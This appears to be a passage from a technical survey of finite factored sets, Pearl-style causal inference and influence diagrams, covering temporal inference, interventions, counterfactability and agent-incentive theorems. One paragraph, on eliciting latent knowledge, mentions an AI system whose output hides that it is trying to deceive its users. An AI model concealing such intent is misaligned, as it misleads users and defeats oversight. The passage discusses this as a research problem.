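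Determinism also causes trouble for PC in the three-bit example. With X, V, Y and Z as nodes, PC eventually tests whether Y and Z are independent given X and V. They are, because X and V fix Y, so PC deletes the true link between Y and Z. An analyst could avoid this by running PC separately on X, V and Y and on X, Y and Z. The first run gives X → Y and the second finds that Y is not a collider, which together imply Y → Z. (This is also a derivation, not a result from the paper.)

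Garrabrant concedes that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that factored sets cannot, and attributes this to the extra assumptions that come with a given list of variables. The wet path is an example, because PC assumes no hidden common causes.

### The same inference in structural causal models

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends the theory to infinitely many factors and real-valued variables, and applies the two-bit argument to structural causal models. Suppose X and Y are non-constant, real-valued variables in a larger model that nobody has observed. If X is independent of X + Y, and would still be if the noise variables had other distributions with the same impossible events, then X is an ancestor of Y in the model's graph.

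The proof assumes that each variable needs its own noise term. By the earlier argument, the history of X is contained in the history of Y, so X's noise term must influence Y. In a structural causal model, that noise term can influence Y only through X.

This goes beyond what FCI infers, because the model may include hidden common causes. But it depends on the assumption about noise, because if X were an exact function of a hidden variable that also influenced Y, X could be before Y in the factored set even with no path from X to Y in the graph.

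Mayer's definition of coincidence also differs from the one behind faithfulness. Mayer keeps the equations fixed and varies only the distribution of the noise. For the two bits, this means keeping Y = X xor V and changing the probabilities of X and V, so X and V always remain independent. The graph X → Y does not restrict the equation, so it allows any pair of error rates, and two equal rates look like a coincidence. In the factored-set method, equal rates are instead evidence for a particular equation.

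### Coincidences and fair coins

One objection to the inference is therefore that an independence may come from the numbers alone. Suppose that 40% of students are above the median in both maths and physics, 40% are below it in both, 10% are above it only in maths, and 10% are above it only in physics. Let X and Y record whether a student is above the median in maths and in physics, respectively. Then V = 1 for 20% of the students above the median in maths and for 20% of those below it. The same is true for physics, so V is independent of each of X and Y.

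This happens whenever two bits are each exactly fifty-fifty, however strongly they depend on each other. If the method inferred an order from each independence separately, it would place X strictly before Y and Y strictly before X.

No model fits this database. Since X and V are orthogonal, every factor of H(V) is in H(Y) by line 3 of the proof. But Y and V are also orthogonal, so H(V) and H(Y) have no factor in common. H(V) must then be empty, which contradicts the statement that V is not constant. The method therefore produces a contradiction instead of a false order. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant suggests using such contradictions to detect distributions that factored sets do not describe well.

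However, the method also fails in some cases where a factored set describes the process exactly. If X in the original example were fair, Y would be fair too, and V would be independent of both. The factors X and V would still have produced the data, but no model would fit all the independences. Two fair coins are the simplest case. Shah calls the exception "accidental", but probabilities of one half are common in practice, including in any data split at the median.

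PC responds differently to the students' results. It finds that V is independent of each of the other two variables, removes both of V's links, and returns X — Y with V on its own. This graph wrongly implies that V is independent of X and Y together, when in fact they determine it. PC gives no warning, although an analyst who compared the graph with the data would find the error. (This comparison is a derivation.)

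Other coincidences can lead the factored-set method to the wrong order. Suppose Y comes first and equals 1 with probability 0.38. If X then differs from Y with probability exactly 7/19 when Y = 1 and 3/31 when Y = 0, the joint distribution is the same as in the table above, so the method would infer that X comes before Y. A small change to either rate alone makes V depend on X, and the method would no longer infer this false order.

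The defence is the same as for Pearl's faithfulness assumption, that exact coincidences have probability zero. Near-coincidences again cause trouble with limited data. If X in the original example equalled 1 with probability 0.49, Y would equal 1 with probability 0.49 when V = 0 and 0.51 when V = 1. Detecting this difference reliably would take roughly 30,000 observations. With fewer, the observer might record Y and V as orthogonal and find that no model fits. The observer could also easily mistake error rates of 0.20 and 0.21 for equal, and might then infer an order for which there is no evidence.

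Garrabrant accepts that neither framework handles probabilities such as 1/2 or 1/4 well, which people often assign when they have no reason to favour one possibility over another. Filan adds that a computer can assign only countably many probabilities, because each is the output of a computation, so a theory that ignores sets of probability zero ignores all of them.

One possible remedy is to add symmetries to the factored set. For a string of five bits, a symmetry that swaps any two positions would allow only distributions in which the bits are independent and have the same bias. The structure would then require equal probabilities, instead of leaving them as a coincidence. Garrabrant has not worked this out and does not expect the fundamental theorem to carry over unchanged.

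### Additive noise

Researchers already had ways to infer the causal direction between two variables. *Additive-noise* methods assume that an effect is a function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Researchers fit Y as a function of X and test whether the remaining noise is independent of X, then do the same with X and Y swapped. If only one direction passes, they infer that direction.

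The two-bit example can be treated as an additive-noise problem, with exclusive or in place of addition and V as the noise. The direction from X to Y passes because V is independent of X, and the reverse fails because V depends on Y. This treatment uses the same independence and gives the same answer. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had based causal discovery on the independence of functions of variables, though only for two binary variables.

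Factored sets add a general explanation of why such tests work. Suppose Y = g(X) + N, where the noise N is orthogonal to X. Then Y and N together determine g(X), so by line 2 of the proof g(X) is before Y. If g is invertible, g(X) carries the same information as X, so X is also before Y. If g squares X, only the square is certain to be before Y, since the sign of X may have nothing to do with Y. Mayer proves a version of the argument for any group operation, such as addition or exclusive or.

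The theory also accounts for the best-known exception. If the relationship is linear and both variables are Gaussian, the noise is independent in both directions. The database would then place X strictly before Y and Y strictly before X, so no model fits. Gaussian variables are in this respect the continuous counterpart of fair bits. (The treatment of g and of the Gaussian case is a derivation from Mayer's results.)

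None of this contradicts Meek's result about equivalence classes, which allows any function from causes to effects. Additive-noise methods and the two-bit inference can infer more about the order because they favor simple functions that leave the noise independent.

### Blue, green, grue and bleen

Garrabrant also interprets the two-bit example as a way to choose between concepts. In this version, a random process independently chooses a symbol's number (0 or 1) and its colour (blue or green). In terms borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, the symbol is *grue* if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and *bleen* if it is a blue 0 or a green 1.

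Definitions alone do not show that colour is the more basic concept, because someone who grew up with grue and bleen could define a blue symbol as a grue 1 or a bleen 0. But we can use the data to choose between them. Let X be the number, let V = 1 mean that the symbol is green, and let Y = 1 mean that it is grue. With the original probabilities, 20% of symbols are green whatever their number, while 80% of the 1s are grue and only 20% of the 0s are. The number is therefore independent of the colour but not of whether the symbol is grue. By the four-line proof, number and colour then come strictly before grue and bleen, which suggests that number and colour are the more basic concepts.

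This works only for some probabilities. If exactly half the symbols were green, half the 0s and half the 1s would be grue, so the number would be independent of both classifications and no model would fit.

Goodman's original puzzle is also harder. In it, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds examined so far are green and were examined before that date, so the data do not contain all four combinations that the inference needs.

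In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant suggests that neural networks may be hard to interpret for a similar reason. Individual neurons may relate to the network's real concepts as grue relates to blue, and a statistical test for the more primitive variables might help find those concepts. Garrabrant hopes this will work but does not expect the present mathematics to apply directly.

### Can a computer do the inference?

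In 2021 Garrabrant left open whether temporal inference is *decidable*, meaning that a program could always determine whether a given database implies a given order. A database can have models of any size, so a program that checks larger and larger models will eventually find a counterexample if the order does not follow, but will never stop if it does. An upper limit on the size of the models it must check, based on the number of outcomes, would let the program stop in both cases.

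A program could also search for proofs like the four-line one. If every order that follows from a database had such a proof, the program could run both searches at once and always reach an answer. Garrabrant does not show that every such order has one, but he told Filan that a search over proofs should at least be able to produce good examples.

Efficiency is a separate problem. The 15 variables on two bits give 15³ = 3,375 possible statements of the form "A is orthogonal to B given C", and the 4,140 variables on three bits give about 71 billion. The three-bit proof uses only six of these statements, so a practical method would need to find the few that matter.

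Some inferences might not need orthogonality. A model with n two-part factors has n adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over k outcomes has k − 1. If n is smaller than k − 1, the model can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible distributions. Data that fit this subset could be evidence for the model even if no two variables are independent. In the two-bit example, the model has two adjustable probabilities and the distribution has three. The subset there contains exactly the distributions in which X and V are independent.

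Garrabrant also suggests a version for filtered data, where the observer never sees some of the outcomes. This version would allow more models and therefore imply less about order.

Mayer later reported writing up the decidability of finite temporal inference and planning to work on efficiency next. Mayer said this in a comment under *using finite factored sets for causal representation*, a forum post on whether the theory could help to learn objects from video or find concepts in language models. Mayer's list of forum posts includes none on decidability or efficiency, and no proof appears to have been published as of December 2026. The 2025 version of *A Theory of Structural Independence* still lists causal discovery as further work and describes its own example as a toy. Neither that paper nor the 2021 and 2024 papers on factored sets test the inference on real data.

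## Is the inferred order causal, and can it support interventions?

In a factored set, one variable is strictly before another if it depends on only some of the factors the other depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the values of the factors become known one at a time, in any order, the earlier variable is never settled after the later one. But a scientist who infers an order usually wants to know what causes what, and what would happen if someone intervened.

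### Ten envelopes

In the online discussion of the 2021 talk *Finite Factored Sets*, a commenter known as cousin_it imagined some envelopes with numbers inside, and three ways in which Alice and Bob might learn the numbers:

1. Alice looks in three envelopes. Bob looks in ten, including Alice's three.
2. Alice looks in three envelopes and tells Bob what she saw. Bob then looks in seven more.
3. Bob looks in ten envelopes and then tells Alice the contents of three.

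If each envelope is a factor, the history of Alice's knowledge has three factors and the history of Bob's has all ten. Alice's knowledge is therefore strictly before Bob's in every story, even the third, where she got her knowledge from Bob. This looked to cousin_it less like causation than like depending on fewer basic facts.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that "causal" was not quite the right word, but thought the definition might still capture what matters about causality. If Alice might misread a number, what she perceives is no longer the same as what the envelopes contain, and it need not come before what Bob perceives. If she cannot misread in any possible world, nobody could change what she perceives without changing the envelopes. Garrabrant endorsed this view, at least provisionally, and thought it pointed to the largest disagreement between his theory of time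 and Pearl's.

We can take Christiano's point further by adding a factor for Alice's mistakes, while Bob makes none of his own:

- If the two read separately, the mistake is in Alice's history but not in Bob's, so neither is before the other.
- If Alice tells Bob, her mistake passes to him. His history then contains all of hers, and her knowledge is still strictly before his.
- If Bob tells Alice and she may mishear, neither person's knowledge is before the other's. But the message Bob sends depends only on the three envelopes, so it is strictly before what Alice hears.

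The order now reflects who told whom. (This extension is a derivation from the definitions.)

A second example from cousin_it is harder to repair. Alice reads three ordinary envelopes and a special one, and accurately tells Bob the contents of only the ordinary ones. Bob reads seven more envelopes. Alice's knowledge is not before Bob's, because her history includes the special envelope and his does not. If she later forgets what was in it, her knowledge becomes strictly before his. So if "before" meant "causes", forgetting something she never told Bob would make Alice's knowledge a cause of his.

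Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of the reason for speaking of time instead of causality. In his view, what Alice knew and what she still remembers are different variables, and the less detailed one can have a different place in the order. In this example, structural time and physical time give different orders.

### What a scientist could conclude

When cousin_it asked what use an inferred "before" would be to a scientist, Garrabrant admitted to having no great answer and took that as a bad sign. He offered three partial ones. If X is before Y, then:

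- someone reasoning about the situation is more likely to know X without Y than Y without X;
- any variable orthogonal to Y, and so useless for learning about it, is also useless for learning about X;
- if X and Y are both nodes in a DAG without deterministic relationships, and no independence in the data is a coincidence, the DAG has a directed path from X to Y.

Only the third is a causal claim. Mayer's later result about ancestors in structural causal models proves a version of it, but only for variables that are nodes in the model's graph.

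Reversible processes raise another problem. If the final state of a system determines the initial state, the parts of the final state could serve as factors equally well, and the order might run backwards. Garrabrant's answer uses two cells, X and Y. At each step X stays the same and Y becomes X xor Y. Suppose the cells start out independent, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 of being 1. After one step, Y is 1 with probability 0.8 if X = 1 and 0.2 if X = 0, so the cells are dependent. After two steps they are independent again, but only because the starting state has come back. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

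The data therefore favour the starting state as the source of the factors, provided its parts were independent. If both cells start at fifty-fifty, however, they stay independent at every step, so the data cannot distinguish the starting state from later ones.

### Is a variable more than its information?

Garrabrant calls his view that a variable is only the information it carries "variable non-realism". He told Filan that this view is something like his real disagreement with Pearl, but he was unsure whether determinism was central to the disagreement or a distraction from it. Variable non-realism and determinism are closely connected, since only variables that determine each other can carry the same information.

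Take a boiler whose pressure X is either high or low, with a gauge X′ that always shows it correctly. An alarm Y sounds when the pressure is high. In one boiler the alarm has its own sensor, so the graph is X′ ← X → Y. In another the alarm reads the gauge, which gives X → X′ → Y. While everything works, both boilers produce the same data. But if someone forces the needle to "high" when the pressure is low, only the second alarm sounds. In a factored set, X and X′ are the same partition and have the same history, so the model cannot express which of them the alarm reads. (The example is illustrative.)

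Pearl's side can reply that the wiring is a fact about the boiler, which an engineer can discover by pushing the needle and would want to know before disconnecting the gauge. Incentive analysis depends on the same kind of fact. In the earlier pair of diagrams where X always copies the decision D, an agent gains from controlling X only if the utility depends on X and not directly on D. Garrabrant objects that Pearl's early methods cannot infer time among deterministically related variables, but makes an exception for experiments.

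For Garrabrant's side, the best reply is that anyone who can force the needle has shown that it can disagree with the pressure. The original set of outcomes was therefore incomplete. Let F be a new factor that records whether the gauge works, is stuck on low or is stuck on high. The gauge then has the history {X, F}. An alarm with its own sensor has the history {X}, while one that reads the gauge has {X, F}, so the two boilers are no longer the same. What Garrabrant denies is only a difference that would show up in no possible outcome. (The treatment of the gauge is a derivation.)

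Christiano defended that denial for decision theory in particular. He thought it unlikely that a good decision should depend on what happens in obviously impossible worlds. Someone who needs to consider such a world can adopt a less informed point of view from which it still seems possible.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that a person will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Garrabrant told Filan that if the prediction is always right, the prediction and the choice are in effect one variable, which determines both whether the predictor fills the closed box and which boxes the person takes. A graph with separate nodes for the prediction and the choice allows an intervention that changes the choice without changing the prediction. The usual causal argument for taking both boxes relies on that intervention.

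Adding factors such as F handles the boiler case, but the modeller has to list in advance the ways each thing could differ from what its causes would normally produce. In a causal graph, the do operator can be applied to any node without such a list.

### The do operator and impossible worlds

In March 2022, Chris van Merwijk asked on a forum what corresponds to Pearl's *do* operator in a factored set. One reader answered that it has no equivalent, because the operator requires causally impossible worlds and a factored set contains only possible ones.

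The earlier example of Y = X xor V shows the problem, with X and V as the factors and the same probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. In the graph X → Y ← V, do(Y = 1) replaces the equation for Y and leaves X and V unchanged. But X and V are equal in 62% of cases, and the factored set has no outcome with X = V and Y = 1, because all four of its outcomes satisfy the original equation. In those cases, we can make Y equal 1 within the set only by changing X or V.

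| How Y becomes 1 | P(X = 1) | P(V = 1) | Does Y = X xor V still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(Y = 1) in the graph | 0.30 | 0.20 | not in 62% of cases |
| Change V where necessary | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| Change X where necessary | 0.80 | 0.20 | yes |
| Condition on Y = 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | yes |

The factored set gives no reason to prefer changing V to changing X. Either change also makes one factor depend on the other, so the factors are no longer independent. (The figures are illustrative.)

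Philosophers face a similar choice about determinism. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, observes that if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories imply that had you chosen differently, either your choice would have violated a law or the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. The do-operator corresponds to the first option because it breaks an equation, while a factored set allows only the second. Gallow proposes an account of counterfactuals that avoids both unwelcome conclusions.

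Another way to see the difference comes from Pearl, in *Causal, Casual and Curious*. Conditioning on Y = 1 removes the worlds where Y = 0 and spreads their probability over all the remaining worlds in proportion. Under certain conditions, we can instead read an intervention as moving the probability of each removed world to the worlds closest to it where Y = 1. For the outcome X = 0, V = 0, the natural choice is a world with the same X and V but with Y = 1, which the four-outcome set does not contain. The two outcomes that do have Y = 1 each differ from the original in one factor, so neither is clearly closer. (The application to the two bits is a derivation.)

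### When setting factors reproduces do

The difficulty disappears if we build the factored set from the graph. In the conversion described earlier, a node has one factor for each combination of its parents' values. X and V have one factor each, and Y has four, which fix its value when (X, V) is (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). These six binary factors give 2⁶ = 64 outcomes. Under the exclusive-or rule, Y's four factors take the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 with probability 1.

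Setting all four to 1 makes Y equal 1 whatever X and V are, while X and V keep their probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, as in the first row of the table. The larger set already contained the "impossible" worlds, with probability zero.

The same method works for any node N and value n in any DAG:

1. One of N's own factors always supplies its value, so setting them all to n makes N = n in every outcome.
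2. A node that is not a descendant of N has none of N's factors in its history, so its value stays the same.
3. Every node other than N still gets its value from its own factors, whose probabilities have not changed.

The resulting distribution is the graph's factorisation formula without the term for N, which is what do(N = n) gives. (The argument is a derivation from the 2024 construction. Garrabrant had already used a similar one in 2022, with a single factor for each node's responses.)

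Cheryl's bananas and migraines show how this differs from observing. Banana-eating has two factors, one for whether she eats a banana when she has a potassium deficiency and one for whether she eats one when she doesn't. With the earlier figures, the probability that she would eat one in both cases is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given that she would, a deficiency is no more likely than usual, so the probability of a migraine is 0.26, as under do. Given only that she eats a banana, it is 0.65. Intervening to make her eat a banana therefore gives the same result as conditioning on her eating one in both cases, which is a more specific event than her eating one.

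This method works only if some setting of the variable's own factors fixes its value. A variable with no factors of its own, such as the sum of two coins, cannot meet that requirement. Even a variable that has its own factor may not meet it. In a graph with only X and Y, V acts as the noise in Y and so belongs to Y alone, but neither V = 0 nor V = 1 fixes Y. V would also need parts that make Y always 0 or always 1.

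### Counterfactability

Garrabrant's November 2022 essay *Counterfactability*, also filed under *Finite Factored Sets*, is about which interventions make sense without impossible worlds. It is more speculative than the main theory and leaves out some proofs.

Let E be an event, and let W be a variable that describes everything we care about. The history of an event is the history of the variable that records whether it happens. E is *counterfactable* relative to W if every variable before E is orthogonal to W given E. This means that once we know E happened, how it came about makes no further difference to W.

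To find what would have happened under E, we start with the actual outcome and replace the values of the factors in E's history with those from some outcome in E. We then read off W. If E is counterfactable relative to W, the result is the same whichever outcome in E we use.

In the earlier example, S is the sum of two coins and T is a noisy copy of S with its own error factor. Suppose both coins show heads and T correctly equals 2. To find what T would have been if the sum had been 1, we can change the coins to 01 or to 10 and keep the error factor the same. T is 1 in both cases, so the event S = 1 is counterfactable relative to T. It is not counterfactable relative to the first coin, which would be 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

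So a variable without factors of its own can still support some interventions. The effect of making S equal 1 is well defined for anything that depends on the coins only through S, and there it agrees with do. The same is true of making Y equal 1 in the exclusive-or example. Only questions about X and V themselves, or about anything else they affect, may have no definite answer. (These applications are derivations.)

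If E is not counterfactable, Garrabrant proposes replacing it with a more specific event that is, and that is no later than E. The original question is then like asking what would happen if someone "did this or did that", which leaves out a detail that matters. The two standard decision theories fill in the detail differently. For Cheryl's banana:

- *Evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by the probabilities given that action, in effect picks a full specification of her deficiency and her responses at random, with the probabilities they have on banana days. The probability of a migraine is 0.65.
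- *Causal decision theory* picks the event that she would eat the banana either way, which gives 0.26.

Garrabrant thinks both are bad rules in general, and that the right event depends on how the agent reaches its decision. In a prisoner's dilemma against someone who thinks similarly, the agent has only part of its reasoning in common with the opponent. The essay gives no procedure for separating that part from the rest.

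If the options are already counterfactable, the two theories agree. Suppose Cheryl chooses between eating the banana either way and abstaining either way. Even the evidential calculation gives a 0.26 probability of a migraine in both cases, so both theories recommend the banana. Garrabrant's general result covers agents that make no observations before choosing.

One commenter objected that almost everything on Earth is part of the history of any real event, such as a snowstorm in Vermont. A counterfactable event might then have to specify nearly the whole state of the world. Garrabrant replied that we can use a coarser model of the world, or take the shared past as given, which leaves much smaller histories. He also suggested treating counterfactability as a matter of degree.

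The essay also applies the idea to eliciting latent knowledge. An AI system's output may leave out factors that helped produce it, including whether the system is trying to deceive its users. Garrabrant would like the system to add notes until the output and notes together contain everything in their own history that bears on what people care about. A commenter pointed out that a complete record of the computation would seem to meet this condition, but people still wouldn't know which part of the record showed deception. Garrabrant agreed and said that the condition should apply to people's understanding of the output.

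## Which theorems could pass between the three formalisms?

Researchers on factored sets and on influence diagrams read each other's work, but they have shared motivation more than mathematics. Kenton and colleagues note that their definition of an agent closely matches one from *Saving Time*, an essay Garrabrant wrote for MIRI just before introducing factored sets, in which agents are ways for the future to influence the past. In their 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues cite both *Discovering Agents* and *Agent Incentives*, and suggest that a theory of causality across levels of abstraction could help people understand agents. Richardson and colleagues thank people from both groups: Matt MacDermott, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, for finding a bug in one of their theorems, and Mayer for catching smaller errors.

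### Agency as time travel

In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant's shortest definition of agency is "time travel", because an agent's actions depend on their expected consequences. Kenton and colleagues see the same reversal in their graph of a mouse on ice, where the arrows between mechanisms run opposite to the ordinary arrows.

The match is not exact. The way the mouse's position responds to its choice, such as the 0.75 probability of moving as intended, comes before the mouse's rule. Garrabrant wants a rough version of the consequence itself to come first, but that probability is not a rough version of where the mouse ends up in a particular trial.

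The essay also discusses loops between agents. A FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will. When two FairBots play each other, both find such a proof, and each one's cooperation then seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant hopes to resolve this loop by placing an abstract proof of cooperation before the actual run of either program.

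### Robust agents and causal models

The 2024 paper on factored spaces also draws on a theorem from the influence-diagram side. Its introduction states that any system able to generalise beyond its training distribution must learn a causal model, and cites *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). But the theorem covers only influence diagrams with one decision and one utility, and only *local interventions*, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for instance by fixing it, shifting it or flipping a bit. For almost all such diagrams, knowing an agent's optimal policy after every local intervention and every random mixture of them is enough to determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables upstream of the utility.

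The proof finds the mixtures at which the best decision switches, as in Levine's earlier example of the two treatments. It assumes that:

- the decision affects the utility directly and not through other variables, as in classification;
- the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment;
- the variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them;
- whoever extracts the model knows the utility function.

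If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the extracted probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be missed. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change. They expected that the first assumption could be dropped. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in an industrial plant.

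The words "almost all" matter for factored sets. The theorem may fail for a set of diagrams whose parameters fill none of the volume of the parameter space. If one variable is an exact function of its parents, all its conditional probabilities are 0 or 1, and such diagrams also fill none of the volume. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about models with derived variables, which are the models factored sets were meant to handle. It might still hold for many of them. (This is a derivation from the statement of the theorem.)

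Where the theorem applies, we can easily restate its conclusion by converting the recovered graph into a factored set. The recovered probabilities then fix the probability of every factor. But the conversion also assumes that a variable's responses to different parent values are independent, and the agent's policies provide no evidence for that.

A successor concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence. It achieves each with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines the probability P of every transition between states, with an error of at most

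√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, we can recover a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. With 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.03. In the proof, we give the agent either-or goals and observe which half it pursues, which shows which half is more likely to succeed. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

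Agents that care only about the next step are an exception, because even an optimal one can have a policy that contains no information about the transitions. But the method can work even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error was low and shrank as they mastered longer goals.

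The successor theorem requires an agent to have less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem does. Suppose the state has two parts, X and Y, and X affects Y within a single time step. The direction of this effect can almost never be determined from the transition probabilities, just as passive data cannot distinguish A → B from B → A. An agent needs to know the direction to cope with interventions on X, but not to pursue any new goal. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Because the recovered model is only a table of transition probabilities, all three formalisms can use it equally well.

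### Value of information for derived variables

The next three tests are derivations from the published definitions and theorems, with illustrative numbers. None of the papers carries them out.

The criterion for value of information is a statement about d-separation, so it carries over directly to finite factored sets for the nodes of a graph. We convert the influence diagram, including its decision, into a factored set, in which a policy sets the probabilities of the decision's own factors. The graph admits value of information for X exactly when X is not orthogonal to the utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations.

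The half of the criterion that rules out an incentive also works for derived variables. Let O be what the agent observes, D its decision and U its utility. Let V be any variable that the decision does not affect, and suppose V is orthogonal to U given O and D. Then:

1. By the fundamental theorem, V is independent of U given O and D, whatever the probabilities of the factors.
2. D's own factors are independent of all the others, and neither O nor V depends on them. Once we know O, observing D = d therefore tells us the same about U as setting D to d.
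3. Given O, each decision has the same expected utility whatever V is, so the agent gains nothing by observing V.

Suppose a greenhouse controller sees the exact temperature, and its reward depends on its decision and on the temperature rounded to the nearest degree. Also observing the rounded temperature has no value, because the controller can do the rounding itself. The ordinary criterion cannot rule out such value, because the graph has an arrow from the rounded temperature to the utility. The factored set does rule it out, because the history of the rounded temperature given the exact one is empty. D-separation with a capital D would give the same answer here.

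It would not in a second case, where an agent sees one coin and whether it matches another, and earns a reward for naming the other coin. Its observations already determine the answer, so also telling it how the other coin landed has no value. D-separation does not detect this, as in the earlier example of a function that runs backwards, but orthogonality does.

The converse does not hold if the utility function is fixed, so a failure of orthogonality does not show that information could be valuable. In the original clinic, for example, age is not orthogonal to recovery given the treatment, yet knowing a patient's age never helps, however the ages are distributed.

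If we can choose the utility function, we can prove a partial converse with a simple bet. Suppose V and another variable W are not orthogonal given O, and the decision affects neither. Then some probabilities for the factors make V and W dependent given O. Say that W = 1 has probability 0.7 after one value of V and 0.3 after another, and that the two values are equally likely. The agent is offered a bet that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if W = 1. If the agent can't observe V, the bet is worth nothing on average. If it can, it bets only when the probability is 0.7, so its average gain over the two values is 0.1.

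This proof requires the utility to depend directly on the decision and W. If the decision affects the utility through other variables, we can choose their equations freely in the graphical proof and make them copies or products of one another. A factored set fixes the definitions of derived variables, so a variable defined as a rounded temperature can't be redefined this way. The general converse therefore needs a new proof.

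Instrumental control carries over less well. For graph nodes, a directed path from D through X to U exists exactly when D is strictly before X and X is strictly before U. For derived variables, this order does not guarantee instrumental control. Suppose a gardener decides whether to water, it may or may not rain, and the harvest depends on both and on pests. Let V record whether exactly one of watering and rain occurred. V depends on the decision and the rain, so it is strictly between the decision and the harvest. But V may be only a notebook entry, and changing it would not change the harvest.

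### The mouse as a factored set

In the example of the mouse on the ice, two of the factors are the ice setting P, with p = 0.75 or 0.25, and the cheese setting Q, with q = 0.9 or 0.1. There are also two factors for whether the mouse slips, one for each ice setting, and two for where the cheese is, one for each cheese setting. These six two-valued factors give 64 outcomes.

| Variable | History |
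|---|---|
| Ice setting | P |
| Cheese setting | Q |
| Decision rule, and the choice it produces | P and Q |
| New position | P, Q and the two slip factors |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | all six factors |

The decision rule is now a derived variable that comes strictly after both settings, while the position and the cheese come after the choice. The facts about consequences come before the choice and the consequences themselves come after it, so there is no loop. A rule that also depended on luck in training would have one more factor in its history and would still come after the settings. If a policy did not depend on the ice or the cheese, its history would contain neither setting.

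An observer could infer this order from data. The mouse should go right if p and q are both high or both low, so any two of the ice setting, the cheese setting and the rule determine the third, as in the two-bit example. If the ice setting is high in 70% of environments and the cheese setting is independently high in 80%, an observer using the method would infer that both settings are strictly before the rule. But the method would fail if an experimenter chose each setting with a fair coin, as many experimenters would.

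The order does not reveal the mouse's goal. Suppose a second mouse gets 1 for the cheese and a further 0.1 for ending up in the right-hand square, so that it also values being there for its own sake. The cheese matters so much more that this mouse makes the same choice as the first in all four combinations of settings. Their rules are therefore the same function of P and Q, even though their goals differ.

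To tell the two mice apart, an experimenter can put the cheese on either side with equal probability. The first mouse then stops responding to the ice, while the second still tries to reach the right-hand square. In a factored set, this adds a third part to Q, for q = 0.5. Given that part, the history of the first mouse's rule is empty and the history of the second mouse's rule is P. Conditional history can therefore express the test, but someone still has to create the new setting, or find an environment that already has it, and know that it breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese.

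### An agent beside a coarser copy of itself

Influence diagrams have trouble representing the same agent at two levels of detail. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. A detailed action and a rough description of it are not independent in this way. Modellers can draw separate diagrams, as with the fine and coarse versions of the actor–critic system, but then no single diagram relates the two descriptions of the agent.

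*Saving Time* explains why adding a node for the rough version does not work well. The natural arrow runs from the detailed action to the rough description, since the action determines the description. For a predictor, however, the rough version needs to come first. We could reverse the arrow to put the rough node upstream, but we could then add another copy of it downstream of the detailed action, and Garrabrant asks what would stop someone from swapping the two copies. A factored set has no two copies to swap, because exact copies are the same variable.

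In Newcomb's problem, suppose one factor, K, determines whether a person takes one box or both, and another determines which hand they use. The full action depends on both factors, while the rough action, one box or two, depends only on K. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, whether it fills the closed box depends on K and an error factor. The rough action is then strictly before both the full action and the filling of the box, which is the order Garrabrant wanted. Neither the full action nor the filling is before the other.

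If the large sum is $1,000,000, setting K to one box gives an expected $990,000, and setting it to both gives $11,000. This calculation assumes that the person chooses K, an extra assumption because a factored set does not specify who controls a factor. To build a counterpart of influence diagrams, we would have to mark some factors as an agent's policy and some variable as its utility. As of December 2026, no published version appears to do this.

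Mechanised graphs can also represent the predictor, with an arrow from the person's decision rule to the predictor's. But their correctness theorem assumes that each agent chooses optimally with the others' rules held fixed. The person therefore can't take into account that the prediction responds to their own rule, even though the graph shows this. With the predictor's rule fixed, taking both boxes gains another $1,000 whatever the prediction, so the person takes both.

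The advantage of factored sets is also limited, because a rough description is strictly earlier than a detailed one only if it ignores some factor that the detailed one depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues hope, more speculatively, that the theory could help with language models that reason about their own thinking, where summaries of thoughts influence more detailed thoughts. But ordinary summaries often depend a little on every factor, in which case they would not be strictly earlier than the thoughts they summarize.

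### Obstacles to a common theory

The first obstacle is that finite factored sets require independent factors. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this independence as in the spirit of the *principle of independent mechanisms*, which Kenton and colleagues drop for agents' decision rules. The mouse example suggests avoiding the conflict by treating the decision rule as a derived variable and only the outside settings as factors. But the modeller then has to know which settings are independent. In the recommender whose click predictions come from past users, for example, users' reactions to posts influence the prediction mechanism, so making both into factors would remove the link between them that the mechanised graph showed.

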